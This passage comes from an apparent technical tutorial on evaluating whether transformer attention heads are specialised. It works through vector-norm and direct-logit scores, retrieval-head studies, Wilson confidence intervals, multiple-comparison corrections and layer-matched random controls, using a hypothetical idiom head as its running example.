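Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, f(xⱼ) is the token's value vector after the output projection, and the double bars denote a vector's length, or norm. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, BERT's heads gave large weights to punctuation and to the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage, but these tokens contributed little. The more attention a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) similarly multiplies attention weight by the length of the value vector to check whether heads in the language model Chinchilla take any information from the positions they attend to.

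Scoring by vector length makes it more important to match phrases on token frequency. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between how rare a word is and how long its vector is, averaged over all of BERT's heads, but only 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. If other models behave the same way, a head could write a longer vector for idioms than for ordinary phrases just because idioms contain rarer words, even if its attention is the same for both.

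The contributions of single tokens can also cancel, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can add up to almost nothing. A tester should also record the length of the whole head output, which shows how much the head writes. The contributions are still needed to show which tokens that output comes from.

### Heads that write almost nothing

How well do these scores identify heads that are doing nothing? Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 scores on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Six of the scores measure:

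- the average weight on the first token
- how concentrated the attention is
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head output at the last token
- the average length of the head output over all tokens

The other six scores are the same quantities divided by the average for the layer. For each input, the researchers zeroed the output of every head that a score marked as inactive. They then checked whether the model still answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, about as well as before.

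When heads were selected by their attention to the first token, an average of 4.61% could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Using the best of the other scores for each model raised this to 12.18%. Choosing the best of eleven scores gives the second figure an advantage over a single score, but one score, the average length of the head output divided by the layer average, ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13.

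The gap was widest for the OLMo-2 models. In the instruction-tuned model, attention to the first token identified 1.46% of heads that could be zeroed, while output length identified about 19.5%. OLMo-2 models often use a later token as an extra sink, which a score based on the first token can't detect. Attention to the first token was the best score in three models, but never by more than 1.2 percentage points.

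The 12% figure applies to MMLU. The same procedure gave an average of 21% on questions about physical common sense and 14% on a test of pronouns. The set of zeroed heads also changed from one input to the next, so a head that is inactive on one text may be active on another. An idiom head could be inactive on nearly every exam question, so the tester should compare a candidate's output on idioms with its output on other text rather than rely on an overall average.

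### Comparing heads in different layers

Raw lengths are hard to compare between layers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues give the example of a value vector of length 1.0 in Llama-3.2-3B, which may be the longest among the heads in the first layer and the shortest in the last. They therefore divide each head's score by the average for its layer:

normalised score = (head's average output length) / (mean of that quantity over all heads in the layer)

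Suppose a head in layer 12 has an average output length of 1.5, and the mean for that layer is 1.0. Suppose also that a head in layer 30 has an average of 3.0, and the mean for that layer is 6.0. The second head writes vectors twice as long, but its normalised score is 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the first.

The normalised score also needed less adjustment between datasets. Marking 15% of heads as inactive in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model required first-token attention thresholds of 0.077 on MMLU, 0.265 on the common-sense questions and 0.109 on the pronoun test. For normalised output length, the thresholds were 0.457, 0.435 and 0.473. Prompt length probably explains much of the difference, because the MMLU prompts were about 3,000 tokens long, which spread attention over more tokens. The comparison doesn't show whether the improvement comes from measuring the output or from dividing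 by the layer average, because the normalised score does both.

Normalising is unnecessary when the tester compares one head's output on idioms with its output on ordinary phrases, since the layer is the same. It can even hide a response, because the candidate's normalised score won't change if every head in layer 12 writes vectors twice as long for idioms. The normalised score is useful for testing whether the candidate differs from its neighbours, but misleading for testing whether it responds at all.

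A tester can measure a head's output before or after the output projection. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured it before, because the projection lets the outputs of different heads cancel. When they repeated the test in three models, measuring after the projection, the average share of heads they could zero hardly changed (8.3% compared with 8.6%).

### The direct effect on the prediction

A long output vector may still be irrelevant to what the model predicts. Before a model converts its results into probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, the logit of a token y is the dot product of the last vector in the residual stream with a learned vector u for that token. Because the residual stream is a sum, each head adds its own term to the logit:

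direct effect on y = u · (head output after the output projection)

Researchers call this direct logit attribution. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) calculates it separately for each token the head reads from. Its example has two heads that both read from the words "Eiffel Tower" when the correct answer is "Yuki". The first gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while the second gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the logit. Scoring the heads by attention would wrongly pick the first.

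The direct effect also has a sign, which the other measures lack. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences with the right person's name. The paper describes name mover heads, which attend to the name and raise its logit, and negative name mover heads, which lower it. Someone who measured only attention weights or output lengths might have put both kinds in one group.

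The direct effect leaves out any effect the head has through later layers. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which traces sign errors in mathematical answers, found late heads in a Gemma model with a direct effect of zero. Removing them still changed the model's preference for the wrong sign on one of the tasks, because later feed-forward networks used their output. The candidate in the running example is in layer 12 of 32, so 20 layers could use its output before the model makes a prediction. It might help the model recognise that "spill the beans" means revealing a secret without directly making any particular next word more likely. A low direct effect would therefore be only weak evidence that the head isn't specialised.

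Choosing the token y is also difficult for idioms, because at "beans" the model is predicting the word after the idiom, and many words could follow. One option is to compare a continuation that suits the figurative meaning with one that suits the literal meaning, and measure how far the head favours the figurative one. The tester would need to choose each pair before looking at the head.

A head can also have a large direct effect that doesn't depend on the text. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examined a head in the first layer of a small four-layer model. The researchers chose prompts whose likely next word had a vector u aligned with the head's output. The head scored highly on direct attribution for these predictions, but its score stayed the same when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text. The same replacement severely changed the results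 for four other high-scoring heads. Replacing the input is therefore an easy way to check any candidate head with a large direct effect.

The final rescaling step seems to be a smaller problem. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) found that direct readings differed mainly in magnitude from the results of replacing each component's direct contribution.

The best main score for the candidate head is probably how much the idiom's earlier tokens contribute to its output. This score includes the effect of the value vectors and doesn't require choosing a word for the model to predict. Attention weights are still worth reporting, because a large difference between the two results would need explaining.

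### Average score and response rate

A head can have a high average score without responding often. Suppose one head scores 0.4 on each of 200 idioms, while another scores 1.0 on 80 and 0 on the other 120. Both average 0.4, but with a threshold of 0.3, the first has a response rate of 100% and the second 40%. The second may be specialised for something those 80 idioms have in common, such as containing a body part, which can't be seen from the average.

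Research on retrieval heads shows the difference in practice. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy information from a long text into the model's answer. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text, and asked a question that the needle answers. A head copies a token if the model is generating that token and the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token in the needle. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies:

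retrieval score of head h = |gₕ ∩ k| / |k|

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle and gₕ is the set of tokens that the head copied. If a needle has 10 tokens and the head copies 9 of them, the score is 0.9. The researchers used three needles, 20 text lengths and 10 positions in the text, for about 600 tests per model. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score over all the tests was above 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads passed, and 45% to 73% had a score of exactly zero.

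An average score of 0.1 could mean that a head copies the whole needle in a tenth of the tests, or a tenth of the needle in every test. Wu and colleagues therefore also report the activation frequency, the share of tests in which the head copies at least one token. This was 1 for 12 heads in a version of Llama-2-7B trained for long texts (the paper's introduction says 13) and for 36 heads in Yi-6B-200K. Other retrieval heads were active only in some contexts, or only on parts of a needle, such as "in Dolores park". Because copying a single token counts as active, a head with an activation frequency of 1 may still copy only a small part of the needle in each test.

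A tester working on idioms should report the average score and the response rate, and preferably a histogram of the scores. If most idioms score either near 0 or near 0.8, any threshold between those values gives a similar response rate. If the scores cluster around 0.3, a small change to a threshold near 0.3 could change the response rate substantially.

### Different scores find different heads

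Which heads count as retrieval heads depends heavily on how they are measured. A later paper, *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), replaced the copying score with the total attention from a question to the relevant passages, and used realistic questions instead of needles. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by the new method were also in the top 32 by the copying score. Two random sets of 32 heads out of 1,024 would share one on average, so the overlap is greater than chance, but three quarters of the heads still differ. Because both the score and the texts changed, we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered more.

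*Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) introduced another attention-based score. In the same model, the top 8 heads by this score included none of the top 8 from the needle test and 3 of the top 8 from Zhang and colleagues' method.

Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, compared two similar scores. One measures how often a head's largest attention weight falls on the needle just before the model answers, and the other measures attention from the answer's tokens to the needle. Of the heads that either score selected, both selected only 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2-7B. Even with one score and one threshold, the number of retrieval heads in OLMo-2 ranged from 81 to 95, depending on text length. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, likewise found that 60% to 76% of the heads they selected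 on texts of 8,000 tokens were still selected at 128,000 tokens.

Bayram's main finding, that retrieval heads differ from other heads in a property of their query matrices, held despite these changes. The direction of the difference in Qwen and OLMo was the same with both scores and with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.3. A claim about a group of heads can hold even if many of its members change, but a claim about one head in layer 12 is more fragile because a different score may not select that head.

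Across six models, Gema and colleagues found important heads more reliably by scoring what each head writes (its direct effect) than by scoring where it attends, but a tester can't assume that direct effect is better in any particular model. In Qwen3-8B, they disabled the 50 top-ranked heads and measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones. The match fell from 0.401 to 0 when they ranked heads by direct effect, to 0.148 when they ranked by attention weights and kept every other step the same, and to 0.292 when they used the copying score of Wu and colleagues. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention ranking did better than direct effect. After they disabled 20 heads, the match was 0.118 with the attention ranking and 0.369 with the direct-effect ranking.

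There is no standard threshold. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) leaves the choice to the researcher. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) instead takes the top 5% of heads. It also repeats each test with an uninformative question and subtracts the resulting score, which removes attention that the relevant passage would receive regardless of the question.

Taking the top 5% of heads works for choosing candidates, but it can't show that any of them is specialised. In a model with 1,024 heads, it always returns 51, even if none is specialised. A fixed threshold is better for testing a claim because it can return no heads. The tester can set the threshold on ordinary text before looking at any idioms, then repeat the count with a few lower and higher values. If the candidate head responds more often to idioms than to the comparison phrases at 0.3 but not at 0.2 or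 0.4, the result depends on the threshold and shouldn't be trusted.

### A confidence interval for the response rate

The candidate head responds to 160 of 200 idioms, or 80%, but another sample of idioms would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty comes from the sampling. The method used to calculate it must produce intervals that contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

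The textbook method, based on the normal distribution, does badly with small samples and extreme rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models and found that its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a head responds to 20 idioms out of 20, the method gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty left. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

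(n p + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z √(n p (1 − p) + z²/4) / (n + z²)

Here n is the number of idioms, p is the observed response rate, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the candidate head, n is 200 and p is 0.8. The first part is (160 + 1.92) / 203.84 = 0.794, and the part after the ± is 1.96 × √32.96 / 203.84 = 0.055. The interval therefore runs from about 74% to 85%. For 20 responses out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

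Anglin (2026, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*) also found the Wilson interval more accurate than the textbook one in simulations of programs that sort texts into categories. The setting is similar because a head's response rate is the share of idioms it "detects". In one of Anglin's examples, a program finds 88% of 30 relevant texts. The textbook interval runs from 76% to nearly 100%, and the Wilson interval from 72% to 96%.

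The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling idioms, not the effect of the choice of score or threshold, or of idioms missing from the list. It also assumes that the tester chose the head before seeing these results. In the running example, the tester chose the head because it scored well on the same 200 idioms, so the 80% figure is probably somewhat too high.

### Count idioms, not tokens or sentences

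The formula treats the n results as independent, so n has to be the number of separate idioms. Suppose the tester puts each of the 200 idioms in five sentences and the head responds in 800 of the 1,000. Entering n = 1,000 gives an interval from 77% to 82%, about half as wide as before. But if the head responds to "spill the beans" in one sentence, it will probably respond in the other four, so those four add little information about idioms in general.

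A common correction replaces n with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

Here m is the number of sentences per idiom, and r is the correlation between results for the same idiom. If r is 0.8, the 1,000 sentences are equivalent to 1,000 / 4.2, or about 238, independent ones, and the interval widens to 74–85%. Anglin found that accurate intervals for texts by the same writers require this kind of correction and an adjustment for the number of writers. A simpler solution is to count idioms instead of sentences, giving each idiom one result, such as whether the head responds in at least three of its five sentences.

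Counting tokens causes the same problem and gives longer idioms more influence. Sentence templates are harder to deal with. If all 200 idioms appear after "My uncle always says that we should", a head that responds to the template will respond to all of them, and correcting for repeated idioms won't reveal this. Idioms that share words, such as "hit the sack", "hit the road" and "hit the roof", aren't fully independent either.

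Wu and colleagues ran 600 tests per model but used only three needles. A head that is active in all 600 has responded consistently across many text lengths and positions, but to only three sentences. Treating the tests as independent would give a Wilson interval from 99.4% to 100%, whereas treating the needles as the items gives 3 out of 3 and an interval from 44% to 100%. The design suits testing where in a text a head can find information. It gives much weaker evidence for a claim about idioms, which concerns the kinds of sentence the head responds to.

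Researchers can make the same mistake when they count heads. Bayram compared retrieval heads with other heads in Llama-2-7B and found a moderate difference. A standard test that treated all 1,024 heads as independent gave a p-value of 0.000007, normally very strong evidence. But heads in the same layer share their inputs, so they aren't independent. When Bayram shuffled the labels only within layers, the p-value was 0.43, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

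With a fixed number of runs, the tester learns more by adding idioms than by adding sentences for each idiom. If the head responds to 80% of the idioms, testing 200 idioms in one varied sentence each gives an interval of 74% to 85%. Testing 20 idioms in ten sentences each also takes 200 runs, but gives a wider interval of 58% to 92%.

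## Compare the candidate with random and generic heads

The tester found the candidate head in layer 12 by scoring 1,024 heads and picking one near the top. Some head will always rank first, even in a model where no head treats idioms differently from other phrases. The tester therefore needs to know how high a head could score through luck, depth or generic behaviour alone.

### Why the top of a ranking always looks special

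Imagine a model with 1,024 heads, each of which responds to half of all phrases, whether or not they are idioms. The tester runs 200 idioms and 200 matched ordinary phrases through it. For each head, they subtract the response rate for ordinary phrases from the rate for idioms. The true gap is zero for every head, but the measured gap varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200), or 5 percentage points. The largest of 1,024 independent random values is usually a little more than three standard deviations above the mean, so the head with the largest gap will typically show about 16 points by luck. The same gap would be remarkable in a head the tester had picked beforehand.

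A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. If the tester calls a head specialised whenever p is below 0.05, about 5% of heads with no preference will pass, or about 51 out of 1,024 such heads.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a head needs a p-value below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. This keeps the chance of any false positives at 5% or less. The Holm correction gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/1,024, the next with 0.05/1,023, and so on until one fails. With 1,024 heads, the two corrections barely differ unless hundreds of heads pass. With four tests and p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.200, only the smallest passes the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. The Holm thresholds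 are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three pass.

A tester who wants a list of promising heads may tolerate some false positives. They can then control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, compares the kth smallest p-value with k × 0.05/1,024 and accepts every result up to the largest k that passes. The threshold for the 20th smallest p-value is about 0.001. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a different method to control the same rate at 10% for 129 features, which are learned directions in a model's activity. Controlling this rate suits a list better than a claim about one head, because that head could be one of the false positives.

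Correcting for the number of tests reduces false positives due to chance, but it doesn't fix a poorly chosen control. In the running example, the candidate responded to 160 of 200 idioms and 60 of 200 unmatched phrases. That difference is about ten standard errors and would remain significant after any of these corrections, even though rare tokens explain most of it. The candidate also responded to 152 of 200 matched phrases, and the one-sided p-value for the difference between idioms and matched phrases is about 0.17 before any correction.

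Choices of score and threshold also count as comparisons. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, studied 192 heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B. Four heads attended strongly to words matching the current one in English sentences and were also among the most important for tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits. All four were in the top 38 for word matching, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.0013. Bektursun then shuffled the scores 10,000 times, each time allowing a choice among three attention scores and three thresholds, and the probability rose to 0.013.

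A fifth head also met the criterion for importance, but it ranked 114th for word matching. Counting it gives a probability of 0.006 for the original score and cut-off. The pattern holds with either adjustment, but neither probability includes both.

Shuffling also works for idioms. The tester randomly swaps the labels "idiom" and "ordinary phrase" within each matched pair, recomputes the gap for all 1,024 heads and records the largest. After 1,000 repetitions, they compare the candidate's gap with the recorded gaps. This accounts for the number of heads searched and for similarities between heads. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary because many heads behave alike. If the tester tried several scores or thresholds, they have to try them all in each repetition.

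### Selecting and testing on different idioms

A simpler method is to split the 200 idioms and their matched phrases into two halves, rank all the heads on one half, and test only the top-ranked head on the other. Because this is a single test, the ordinary threshold of 0.05 applies. In the imaginary model without idiom heads, the chosen head's gap would average zero on the held-out items. Testing on 100 idioms instead of 200 makes the result less precise, raising the standard deviation of the gap from 5 points to 7. Collecting another 200 idioms avoids this.

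In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) split the items this way before computing any head's effect. The held-out half must not influence which head is chosen, so it is no longer held out if the winner fails and the tester then tries the runner-up on it. The halves also need different idioms, not just different sentences with the same idioms. "Hit the sack" and "hit the road" should go in the same half, or a head that responds to "hit the" will pass on both halves.

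*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals are too optimistic for a component chosen because it looks best among many. It recommends reporting the plain estimates alongside Bonferroni-corrected intervals, which is a reasonable fallback when there are too few idioms to split.

Passing a held-out test shows that the result wasn't a fluke of selection, but not that the head is specialised. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) studied models that answer questions about audio recordings and ranked their heads by how well each head tracks a particular speaker. In one model, 94 of the top 100 heads were the same on a new set of recordings. Das rightly treats this agreement only as a sign of precise measurement. A previous-token head isn't specialised for idioms, but it would also score the same on any two halves of an idiom list.

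The selection procedure should also be able to find no specialised heads, because a ranking produces a top five for any task. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) required the top five to affect the target task without broad damage to other tasks. Of 18 combinations of model and task, 13 passed. In two, the heads affected the target but also much else, and in three they failed the selectivity criterion.

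### Which heads to compare with

Held-out items show whether the candidate's gap is real. Other heads show whether it is unusual. The comparison should use the gap between idioms and matched phrases, not the response rate for idioms, because a perfect previous-token head has a response rate of 100% and a gap of zero. From loosest to strictest, the options are:

| Control heads | What they share with the candidates | What could still explain a difference |
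|---|---|---|
| Random heads from any layer | Number of heads | Depth, attention habits, output size |
| Random heads from the same layers | Number and depth | Attention habits, output size |
| Heads from the same layers with similar attention or output size | Number, depth and the chosen property | Other generic behaviour |
| Known generic heads | A generic behaviour that the candidate might have | Generic behaviour that nobody included |

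*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) used the loosest kind of random comparison, five random orderings that matched the number of heads but not their layers. This is a weakness because heads at different depths do different work. Heads in the first layers have little more than single tokens to work with, while later heads can use the results of many earlier steps. A candidate in layer 12 might therefore differ from random heads only because of its depth.

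To match layers, the tester gives each control set the same number of heads in each layer as the candidate set. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a selected set with two heads in layer 10 and one each in layers 15 and 19. Each control set therefore has two random heads from layer 10 and one each from layers 15 and 19. The study drew 120 such sets for each random seed.

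Das's results show how much layers can matter. Of the top 100 heads for tracking speakers in audio, 66 to 74 were also in the top 100 for a written version of the task. Two random sets of 100 would share about 10 heads in a model with 1,024 heads, and about 6 in one with 1,600. But both real sets were concentrated in the middle layers, and when Das drew random heads from the same layers, the expected overlap was about 20 to 25. The observed overlap is still far above chance, but ignoring layers would have made the estimate of chance overlap two to three times too low.

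To compare the candidate with known generic heads, the tester first finds the model's clearest previous-token, induction, rare-word and sink heads on text without idioms, then measures their gaps on the idioms and matched phrases. If a rare-word head has a gap as large as the candidate's, the candidate's gap is poor evidence that it specialises in idioms. This comparison has no p-value, because the tester chooses the generic heads for what they do rather than at random.

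*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also proposes running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If a search through 1,024 untrained heads also finds one that responds to 80% of idioms, the search can find such heads without any training. Passing this control is necessary but not sufficient. For example, BERT's best adjective head easily beat an untrained model but barely beat a simple position rule.

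### From a comparison to a p-value

With random control sets, the tester can calculate a p-value from the candidate's rank:

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

Here R is the number of random sets and b is the number that score at least as high as the candidate set. Adding 1 to both R and b includes the candidate as one of the sets, so p can never be zero. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, which occurs when the candidate outscores all of them. With 250 random sets, the minimum is 0.004. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 1,024 tests would take at least 20,479 random sets.

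A single head may have too few layer-matched controls. Layer 12 has only 31 other heads, so the candidate's layer-matched p-value can't go below 1/32, or 0.031. That is too high to be significant after correcting for 1,024 tests, which is another reason to choose the head on separate idioms. In the running example, suppose the candidate's gap on new idioms is again 4 points and 9 of the other 31 heads have a gap at least as large. Then p is 10/32, or 0.31, so the candidate's gap is not unusual for its layer.

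The rank also doesn't show how far apart the scores are. A head that narrowly beats 31 others gets the same p-value as one that beats them by 40 points, so the tester should report the control scores along with the p-value.

### Twelve ways to find heads that look at images

The most thorough example of these controls comes from models that read images as well as text. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, examined how researchers identify heads that attend to the part of an image a question is about. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six pictures, asked about one picture, and ranked heads by how much attention they gave it. They then varied three choices:

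- The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck.").
- They read the attention from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question, or from the tokens of the generated answer.
- The pictures were either comic panels or photographs.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 settings, each with its own top 100 heads. The table shows how many heads stayed in the top 100 when one choice changed.

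| What changed | Median number of shared heads | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | not given | 96–99 |
| Pictures | 84 | 78–91 |
| Type of question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Tokens from which attention was read | 49 | 36–79 |

The method is very repeatable, but about half of the "image heads" depend on where the researcher reads the attention. Similarly, the tester in the running example reads attention from the idiom's last token, and reading it from the following word could produce a substantially different list of idiom heads.

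Kadir and Sonntag run two tests on every set of heads. In the steering test, they show the model a grid of four pictures and force the selected heads to attend to one of them. The score is the probability of the correct answer when the heads attend to the correct picture, minus its probability when the heads attend to a wrong one. In the necessity test, they stop the heads from attending to the image, measure how far the probability of the correct answer falls, and subtract the fall for an image that doesn't show the answer. They compare each of the 12 sets with 20 layer-matched random sets.

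No discovered set steered significantly better than its random sets, with p-values ranging from 0.14 to 1.0. The lowest p-value came from the set found with comics, named objects and attention from the question's tokens. That set scored 0.173 and its 20 random sets averaged −0.086, but 2 of the 20 scored at least as high as the discovered set, so p is 3/21, or 0.14.

On necessity, by contrast, all four sets found from the question's tokens beat all 20 of their random sets, and none of the four found from the last token did. But with 12 settings, the Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12, or 0.0042, and 20 draws can't give a p-value below 0.048. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 random sets for each of the two settings that combined named objects with the question's tokens. The sets found in those two settings scored 0.116 and 0.126, while their random sets averaged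 0.002 and −0.001, a difference of 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations. Both p-values were 1/251, or 0.00398, which is 0.048 after multiplying by 12 for the correction.

Kadir and Sonntag correctly describe these two as the only sets individually above random controls after correction. But the other ten could not have passed with 20 draws, so their failure isn't evidence that the model can work without them.

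The stricter controls make the necessity result more convincing. Kadir and Sonntag drew new random heads that came from the same layers as the candidate heads and gave similar amounts of attention to images, and every necessity effect remained. The 100 heads with the most attention to images scored −0.002, so high attention to images doesn't by itself make heads necessary. They also tested sets that they expected to cause general damage: the strongest attention-sink heads, heads that attend mostly to text, three whole layers, and random sets of 200 and 400 heads. None of these sets scored above 0.025.

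The negative result for steering is less certain because it may depend on how strong the intervention is. The default setting adds 10,000 to the attention scores before softmax, which leaves a head almost no attention for anything else. In a pilot that added only 3, the two sets with the strongest necessity results scored 0.869 and 0.789, and each beat all five of its random sets. With five random sets, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, so this is only weak evidence that the discovered heads steer better than random ones under a gentler intervention.

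### One random set is not a baseline

Across the 240 layer-matched random sets in the steering test, scores ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. A discovered set that scored 0.15 would look far better than random if compared only with the lowest of these, and far worse if compared only with the highest. Even the 20 random sets for a single setting, all with the same number of heads in each layer, differed by up to 1.1. Kadir and Sonntag point out that two earlier studies of image heads each relied on one random set. Their own tests on five further models also use only one, so those results are weaker than the main experiment's.

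Das found similar variation in audio models. In Ultravox, a set of 29 heads steered the answer to the intended speaker in 38% of trials, while five layer-matched random sets of the same size did so in anywhere from 0.8% to 65%. Comparison with a single random set could have made the 29 heads look either useless or highly effective. In Qwen2-Audio, five random sets of 34 heads all fell between 13% and 16%, so one would have been enough, but a tester can't know that without drawing several.

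A confidence interval computed only by resampling the test items doesn't solve this. It estimates how much the result would change with other recordings or idioms, but not with other random heads. Das found that the choice of random heads was the larger source of variation in comparisons of this kind.

Once the tester has computed a score for every head, drawing more random sets takes almost no extra compute. The tester can average the idiom gaps of 1,000 random sets without running the model again. More draws require more runs only when the tester has to intervene on a whole set at once, as in the steering test.

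### How much of the effect remains after matching

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used layer matching to test the "receiver heads" it identified in a reasoning model with 1,920 heads. These heads concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences in the model's reasoning. They are more common in late layers, so a control from random layers would have confused the effect of disabling receiver heads with the effect of disabling late heads. The researchers therefore compared disabling receiver heads with disabling the same number of other heads in each layer.

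With no heads disabled, the model's accuracy on 32 mathematics problems was 64.1%. Disabling 128 receiver heads or 128 control heads made no significant difference. Accuracy fell to 48.8% with 256 receiver heads disabled and to 52.7% with 256 control heads disabled. With 512 disabled, it fell to 27.7% and 37.3% respectively (p = 0.02 for the difference).

Performance fell by 36 percentage points when 512 receiver heads were disabled, and by 27 when 512 other heads in the same layers were disabled as a control. Only about a quarter of the loss therefore depends on the heads being receiver heads. The evidence for this difference is modest. If the three numbers of heads count as three tests, a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value from 0.02 to 0.06. The test also accounts for uncertainty from the choice of problems but not from the choice of control heads.

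In some late layers, more than half of the heads were among the top 512, which left too few other heads to match them. Bogdan and colleagues therefore used the lowest-scoring heads in those layers as controls, even if some of them were receiver heads. In a layer with 60% receiver heads, a third of the control heads were receiver heads too. This overlap probably reduced the difference between the two conditions.

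Bektursun used a single control head, matched to the candidate on several properties. The experiment placed one layer of Gemma inside a system that learned to move blocks in a simulated robotics task. Removing head 28 of layer 26, one of the four word-matching heads, cut the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, a loss of 53.3 percentage points. Removing head 5 of the same layer, which scored low on word matching, lowered the success rate by 16.7 points, so the first loss was 3.2 times the second. When Bektursun repeated the training with five random seeds, the average ratio was 1.8.

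Head 5 was a weak comparison. When Bektursun removed each of the layer's 32 heads in turn, removing head 5 caused only the 23rd-largest loss. The average loss for the heads other than head 28 was about 25 points. Head 28's loss was 2.1 times that average, compared with 3.2 times head 5's loss. Head 28 ranked fourth, which gives a p-value of 4/32, or 0.125.

Bektursun then picked the three heads closest to head 28 on each of three properties:

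| Property matched | Average loss from removing the matched heads (points) | Loss for head 28 ÷ that average |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the head's output | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| Variability of the head's output | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| Size of the output-projection weights | 45.6 | 1.2 |

The size (norm) of the output projection limits how strongly a head can write to the residual stream. When head 28 is compared with heads whose output projections are of similar size, nearly all of its advantage disappears. This suggests that head 28 matters because it writes strongly, not because it matches words.

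That reading may be too strong, since it rests on three heads. Two of them did more damage than head 28, with losses of 60.0 and 56.7 points, which means the third lost only about 20. Across all 32 heads, projection size did not significantly predict the damage once Bektursun controlled for the other properties in a regression, and head 28 kept its rank after an adjustment for projection size. The two ratios of 2.8 aren't independent confirmations, because the same three heads were the closest match on both properties. With so few controls, the losses of the individual heads are more informative than any of the ratios.

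Within layer 26, heads with higher word-matching scores tended to cause less damage, which is a more serious problem for head 28. Bektursun concludes that word-matching scores identify important heads across the six layers as a group, but don't predict which head in a layer will matter most.

### Random circuits as a reference

The choice of control pool can reverse a test's result. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) found this for circuits, which are sets of connections between heads and other components that supposedly carry out a task. Shi and colleagues compare a proposed circuit's score with a reference distribution of scores from many random circuits built from paths through the model. Changing the size of the random circuits, or the part of the model they come from, makes the test easier or harder to pass.

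They examined six circuits. Two were synthetic and came from small transformers that others had built to reverse a sequence or to compute the proportion of one symbol in it, so the correct circuits were known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. These four continue repeated sequences (induction), name the right person in a sentence (indirect object), pick a later year (greater-than) and predict variable names in code documentation (docstring).

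Shi and colleagues used three strict tests to compare each circuit with an ideal. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often. In the independence test, the model's performance without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's performance. In the minimality test, the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. To measure the effect of removing an unnecessary connection, they added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the new connections, and used the resulting changes as the reference. They applied the Bonferroni correction because they tested many connections per circuit.

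| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal (synthetic) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion (synthetic) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The synthetic circuits pass every test, which suggests that the tests work on correct circuits. The greater-than circuit fails the minimality test by a wide margin, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half of its connections without making it a worse approximation of the model.

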